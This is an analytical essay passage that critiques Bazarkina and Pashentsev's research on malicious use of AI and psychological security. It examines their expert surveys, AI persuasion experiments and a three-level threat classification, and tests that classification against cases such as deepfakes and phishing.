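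The same report contains his first expert survey. He looked mainly for researchers in political science, international security and law who had already shown an interest in the political side of AI. He invited 58 people from 14 countries, and 19 from ten countries took part between June and October 2021, including seven from Russia and three from Vietnam. Pashentsev already knew seven of the 19, but this probably did not affect who replied, since about a third of both acquaintances and strangers took part. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because people who study a threat are more likely to think it serious.

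The questionnaire had 13 questions, several of them about Northeast Asia. Two asked how much MUAI increases the threat to IPS, today and by 2030:

| Answer | In 2021 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 5 | 10 |
| Noticeably | 10 | 9 |
| Only slightly | 4 | 0 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |

The British researchers Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay submitted a joint questionnaire, which the totals apparently include twice. Pashentsev thinks the experts disagreed about the present partly because of the "limited statistical base" for MUAI in this field, a fair admission that they had few incidents to judge from.

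The table shows that this group was worried and expected things to get worse. It does not show a new quality of threat, because none of the four answers means that, and the experts may have differed over what counts as "noticeably" or "strongly". Some of the written answers were also more cautious than the totals. Bakir and McStay noted that nobody had proved that emotive and false campaigns on social media had changed the result of an election, and that perhaps nobody ever would. Matthew Crosston, the American respondent, objected to treating MUAI as a threat on a par with physical weapons and thought the deeper problem was people's failure to judge information. Pashentsev himself attributes the worst case for 2030 to deepening social crises that strengthen antisocial actors, not to progress in AI. If he is right, AI is an aggravating factor and the hypothesis gives it too much weight.

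The 2022 survey was slightly larger, with 25 experts from 12 countries, and again covered the present and 2030. Pashentsev gives no counts in his summary, so readers cannot tell from it whether opinion had shifted. He argues instead from new examples, including one in which researchers reversed an AI model for drug discovery so that it looked for toxic substances. He suspects that a similar reversal could find the best ways to harm public consciousness. The analogy is weak because chemists can give a computer a measure of toxicity to maximise, but nobody has a comparable measure of harm to public consciousness.

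### What AI persuasion experiments add

Experiments now provide some of the evidence that the 2019 article lacked. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI model talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website.

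The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second. This is strong evidence that AI can move people to political action, which was largely a guess in 2019. It is weaker evidence that the threat is new in quality, because Hackenburg and colleagues found effects similar to, and in many cases larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing in earlier experiments. A machine that matches a good canvasser is a serious tool for a propagandist, but its main advantage is again scale, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

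Persuasion also worked differently from what Bazarkina and Pashentsev expected. Their threat list and first scenario stress analyzing individuals' emotions and attachments. In earlier experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that extra training for persuasion and better instructions to the model increased persuasiveness more than tailoring messages to the person did. Training raised it by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which supports Bazarkina and Pashentsev's concern about deception.

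Those experiments measured opinions, and the 2026 trials suggest that opinions do not predict action well. The versions of the AI that changed people's attitudes most did not obtain the most signatures. Facts helped change minds, but instructing the model to rely on them was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

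This last finding is the most relevant to terrorism, since a recruiter also looks for sympathisers who have not yet acted. But it does not show that a chatbot could recruit terrorists at a similar rate. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, and the researchers do not know whether their results extend to behaviour that takes more effort or carries more risk. They also paid people to take part and warn that it may be hard to get the same attention outside a paid survey, whereas a terrorist group would first have to persuade strangers to start the conversation.

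## The three-level classification and how it sorts real cases

The five scales from 2019 cover how far and how fast an attack spreads and how much damage it does, but not what the attacker wants. Bazarkina and Pashentsev considered the attacker's aim in their 2020 article on the BRICS countries, which sorts threats to psychological security into three levels. They credit the levels to Pashentsev's chapter on AI and terrorism in the book they edited with Greg Simons that year. The abstract of their 2019 article lists only the scales.

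### How the levels work

- **Level one:** someone spreads a false image of AI. In 2020 this meant an exaggeratedly negative image, which could slow the adoption of AI and cause social tension.
- **Level two:** someone uses AI to do harm, but an attack on the public's mind is not the main goal. The examples are hostile drones, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of cryptocurrencies.
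- **Level three:** someone uses AI mainly to cause psychological damage. Bazarkina and Pashentsev think this could eventually let aggressors control public consciousness.

An analyst classifies a case by asking whether the attacker used AI and whether the attack mainly targeted people's minds. A case that involves no use of AI can belong only to level one, and only if its message is about AI, so ordinary propaganda on other subjects falls outside the scheme.

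A threat can also move up a level. If thieves use AI to steal a large sum from a bank, the customers' shock is a side effect and the theft stays at level two. If the thieves also use AI to run a wide information campaign, the threat rises to level three. This distinction is useful to defenders because a bank's engineers can deal with the theft, but someone else has to deal with the campaign.

The rule fits terrorism less well. Terrorists usually attack to frighten people who are not there, so the mind is their main target from the start. Yet in his 2024 summary for RIAC, Pashentsev puts a terrorist drone attack at level two and raises it to level three only if the attackers add "broad information support". In practice he seems to look for an information campaign, which is easier to observe than the attackers' aim.

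The level numbers don't measure severity, although Bazarkina and Pashentsev call level three the "highest". Pashentsev accepts that threats at the first two levels could be catastrophic for humankind, yet a deepfake that fools nobody would still rank above an attack that cuts off a city's electricity.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, instead sorts threats into digital, physical and political domains. An investigator can usually work out the domain from the damage, even without a suspect, but the level in Bazarkina and Pashentsev's classification depends on the aim, which may stay unknown for years.

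### Seven cases from 2020

The cases in the 2020 article come from China, India and Russia, with none from Brazil or South Africa. "Implied" in the table means that Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't name a level, but their description suggests one.

| Case | Level | AI use shown? | Malice shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The financier George Soros warns at Davos in 2019 that AI could strengthen totalitarian control in China | One | No, and level one requires none | No |
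| A fake login page for the Chinese Foreign Ministry's email, discovered in 2019 | Two | No | Yes, it apparently collected officials' passwords |
| Two chatbots on the Chinese company Tencent's messenger criticise the Communist Party or praise America, 2017 | None yet; three if someone trained them to do it | Yes | No |
| A pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub | Three (implied) | Yes | Yes |
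| Deepfakes of the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari, 2020 | Three (implied) | Yes, in his party's own videos | No for those videos; unclear for a clip that someone else altered |
| About thirty fake Russian websites for family benefits, 2020 | Two (implied) | No | Probably, though many sites were still blank |
| Google lowers the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in its search results, 2017 | Two "or higher" | Probably, through its ranking algorithms | Disputed |

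Only the Ayyub case clearly involves both AI and malice. Bazarkina and Pashentsev concede that they have no information that the benefit fraudsters used AI, and say only that the risk exists. They also say they are not accusing the developers of the Tencent chatbots of trying to discredit China. A chatbot that learns from ordinary conversations may repeat the opinions in them, which can embarrass a government even if no one meant harm.

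Tiwari's party made campaign videos in which he appeared to address voters in Haryanvi and English, and sent them to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. The party's spokesman then complained that someone had altered another clip of Tiwari, and worried about what opponents might do with the technology.

The rule for moving up a level is also looser for the fake login page than for the bank example. Bazarkina and Pashentsev write that the page could rise to level three if all interested parties learned of the stolen data. That would require no further use of AI, and perhaps no campaign by the thieves.

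The classification of the Google case depends on Google's motive. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, said that the search engine had to fight misinformation, and that he opposed censorship but favoured ranking. Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite RT's reply that Google had told the US Congress it had found no manipulation of its platform by RT. This is weak evidence of malice, because an outlet can publish misinformation without manipulating a search engine.

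Besides the joint working group on MUAI, Bazarkina and Pashentsev recommended that the BRICS countries consider a communication network with high-quality machine translation. They admitted that the network would need protection, because a corrupted translation of an official document could be as provocative as a deepfake. They also wanted Russia to develop social media with a much larger foreign audience.

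### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Pashentsev devotes a chapter to the levels in *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023). In another chapter, he and Bazarkina return to the BRICS countries. The 2024 report from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, which covers ten BRICS countries, refers readers to the handbook for a fuller account of the levels.

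By then level one had broadened. Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko (2023), in *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use*, describe distorted attitudes that range "from excessively negative to excessively positive". According to the 2024 report, inflated hopes are dangerous because they can push up the value of technology companies until it collapses, and lead governments into bad decisions. The broader version is an improvement, because a promoter who lies about an AI product can do as much damage as someone who spreads panic.

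Pashentsev also writes that level three would make the other two levels auxiliary if it gave an attacker "reliable control" over an enemy's mind. There would be little reason to sabotage a country whose people already did what the attacker wanted. But in the same report he lists nine possible advantages of AI in psychological warfare and counts only six as achieved. The credibility of generated material and its intellectual and emotional force are among those not yet "practically implemented." An attacker would need both of these to control a population, so the claim about level three is a forecast about technology that Pashentsev considered unfinished.

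Pashentsev adds a border zone between levels two and three for cases such as a deepfake that briefly deceives a particular person as part of a fraud. A deepfake that shapes the reactions of a mass audience belongs to level three, so the classification depends on the size of the audience as well as the aim.

One of the report's own examples is an honest mistake, which has no obvious place in the classification. In January 2019 people in Gabon mistook a genuine video of President Ali Bongo for a deepfake, which the report gives as the reason for a failed coup. Pashentsev discusses this under level three, although nobody had used AI to make the video. The case shows that suspicion of AI can be dangerous by itself.

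Pashentsev expects "new Luddite" movements at level one and more automated hacking at level two. At level three he cites CounterCloud, an experimental system that wrote anti-Russian disinformation for less than $400 a month. Its creator judged the content convincing 90% of the time but never released the system on the internet. The experiment is good evidence that such propaganda is cheap to produce, but it did not test whether the public would believe it.

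### Russia in the 2024 report

In their chapter on Russia, Bazarkina and Pashentsev again discuss the hostile reaction to Moscow's AI law under level one, and add "manipulation of fears of job loss". They cite a survey of more than 2,000 people in which 58% feared that AI might take their jobs. In the survey, 60% knew what AI was, and only 14% of those fully trusted it. Their example of this manipulation is a dispute over audiobooks, in which the narrators' union asked parliament to regulate voice synthesis after two Russian services began to use AI voices. They name nobody who manipulated the narrators, who had reason to worry anyway because the services were already using AI to do their work. They also give no Russian example of inflated hopes.

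Level two now includes the fake benefit sites, though there is still no evidence that they used AI. Much of the other material is about phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The Russian regulator removed more than 7,200 phishing resources in the first quarter of 2023, up from at most 2,000 a year earlier. Bazarkina and Pashentsev take an earlier rise in phishing as a sign that attackers quickly master AI, but criminals could send more messages without it. In one scam, a Telegram bot offered to find intimate photographs of any person for 399 roubles. It was advertised as running on ChatGPT, but victims paid and received nothing, so the bot may not have used AI at all.

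One of the stronger cases is from 2021, when fraudsters used a deepfake of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of Tinkoff Bank, to collect the contact details of would-be investors. The chapter also quotes an AI developer who warns that a program can imitate a voice from a recording of 3 to 20 seconds.

The clearest case at level three occurred on 5 June 2023, when radio and television stations in some Russian regions broadcast a deepfake address by Putin that announced mobilisation and martial law in three regions. It reached the public during a war and could have caused panic without any theft or sabotage.

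Level three also includes two much more doubtful cases. One is the deranking of RT and Sputnik, which Bazarkina and Pashentsev move up from "second-level or higher" on the same facts from 2017. The other is a 2020 advertisement by the American group RepresentUs, in which deepfakes of Putin and Kim Jong-un tell Americans that they are destroying their own democracy. The advertisement ended by telling viewers that the footage was not real, and it was meant to get them to check their voter registration. Bazarkina and Pashentsev object that it reinforced a stereotype of Russia's leader. Perhaps it did, but putting it on the same level as a forged declaration of martial law ignores the difference between a disclosed fake and a deception.

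### An invented theft as a test

The levels become hard to apply in a more complicated version of Bazarkina and Pashentsev's bank example. This version and its grading are illustrations and do not come from their work. In this hypothetical case, hackers spend months preparing and then steal billions of dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange. They trick employees with sham job interviews and hijack one of the exchange's own AI tools, and investigators blame a foreign government.

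This fits level two best, because the thieves want money and Pashentsev's examples for that level include the "reorientation of commercial AI systems". But the hijacked tool may be the only part of the crime that involves AI, and the levels do not distinguish such a crime from one that depends on AI throughout.

The sham interviews are harder to place because they work by deceiving people. If the thieves use AI to pose as someone else, the interviews fall on the border between levels two and three. Without AI they are ordinary fraud. The case would reach level three only if the thieves also did something like using an AI-driven rumour campaign to start a run on other exchanges. Panic among the robbed exchange's customers would not be enough.

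The level would also be the same if a private gang carried out the theft. But the culprit matters a great deal to international psychological security, because accusing a government can damage relations between states even if the thieves say nothing publicly.

### Sincere warnings and hidden motives

Level one is the hardest to apply. According to the 2024 report, AI is not directly involved at this level, so calling these threats malicious uses of AI is odd, like calling a false rumour about a vaccine a malicious use of the vaccine. A speaker must deliberately distort the facts for a statement to count as a level-one threat rather than an opinion, and this is difficult to prove.

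An example from Pashentsev and colleagues shows how a sincere warning can be classified as a first-level threat. The Moscow metro lets passengers pay by face recognition, but fewer than 2% of Muscovites had joined after a year and a half. The researchers say that human rights activists and "opponents of technological progress" deliberately support negative attitudes to the system, and call the situation a "vivid example of the first-level threat". Yet they also say that these critics "believe" the technology is meant to establish control over citizens. Critics who believe this may be wrong, but they are not deliberately deceiving anyone. The researchers themselves warn that criminals could steal biometric data for blackmail, and they expect the government to extend face recognition to more places.

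Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic attempt in *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China*. They used a language model to classify the tone of 496 Fox News articles about AI published between March 2022 and February 2023. It rated 86% as negative and 14% as neutral. They also read more than thirty articles about AI in China, found them "extremely biased", and classed the mainstream media's widespread attempts to sow doubt about Chinese AI as level-one threats.

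Their own data weaken this conclusion, because coverage was more than 80% negative for every country they examined, including the United States. Fox News was therefore negative about AI in general. They acknowledge this and reason that Fox News could hardly be expected to treat America's main rival more kindly. Tone is also a poor guide to honesty, because an accurate article about AI-guided weapons would probably count as negative. To show manipulation, they would have to find false claims and evidence that the journalists knew they were false.

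### Who counts as antisocial

Pashentsev's definition of MUAI allows for corrupt state institutions in any country, and he writes in the 2024 report that he does not idealise the BRICS countries, but he still mostly suspects the West. He cites Gallup polls in which few Americans trust Congress, big business or the news media, and considers it "logical to assume" that institutions with so little trust produce malicious actors. This does not follow, because public distrust of an institution does not establish that it misuses AI, and in a country where criticism is risky people may report more trust than they feel.

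The Russia chapter mentions influence operations run from Russia only when it reports US intelligence agencies' accusations about the 2016 election. It concludes that external threats to Russia are growing with the "hybrid warfare" of the United States and its allies. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, finds that networks linked to Russia and China have used AI tools in their operations since at least 2022, two years before the chapter came out. She names the Social Design Agency, a pro-Kremlin contractor that developed the Doppelganger operation, and Storm-1516, which has tried to discredit Ukraine, elections and European politicians. Under Bazarkina and Pashentsev's classification, such operations belong at level three if they use AI.

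Hanhijärvi describes Russian efforts as often uncoordinated and amateurish, with varying success, and says they rely on AI tools anyone can get. According to leaked documents, Russian operators treat attention from Western media as a "metric of success", so alarmed reporting may help them. Her publisher, a centre in Helsinki, serves the EU, NATO and 35 states, and her paper covers only China and Russia, not Western operations.

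Bazarkina and Pashentsev's chapter is about threats to Russia, not from it, which partly explains why it omits Russian operations. But they define international psychological security as the protection of relations between states, and a Russian operation against a French or German election damages those relations as surely as an American one against Russia. The report's introduction, which surveys threats worldwide, also discusses at length how US technology companies have helped Ukraine. The classification does not require this selection of cases, and an analyst in Kyiv could use the same levels to produce a very different list.

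### The argument from combined effects

The best defence of Bazarkina and Pashentsev's approach is that separate studies of deepfakes, bots and predictive analytics miss the "synergy" between them. Pashentsev made this argument in the 2024 report and again, with co-authors, in the article on China. Suppose that one program forecasts when a city is likely to riot, another forges a video of police brutality, and a network of bots spreads the video that evening. A specialist studying only one of these tools might consider the problem manageable and miss that the city faces all three at once.

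An incident from May 2023 gives the argument some support. Several verified Twitter accounts, including one that falsely claimed a connection with Bloomberg News, shared a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The stock market dipped briefly before officials denied the story. The picture appeared to be AI-generated, but much of its effect probably came from the accounts that shared it, which someone who studied only the image would miss.

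An analyst can use the levels to record such combinations and to follow a campaign as it grows. The levels do not show that the combined effect is larger than the sum of its parts, as "synergy" implies. Researchers could test this by showing one group a deepfake, another a burst of bot messages and a third both, then comparing how far each group's beliefs changed. Bazarkina and Pashentsev report no such comparison, and most of their cases involve a single technique.
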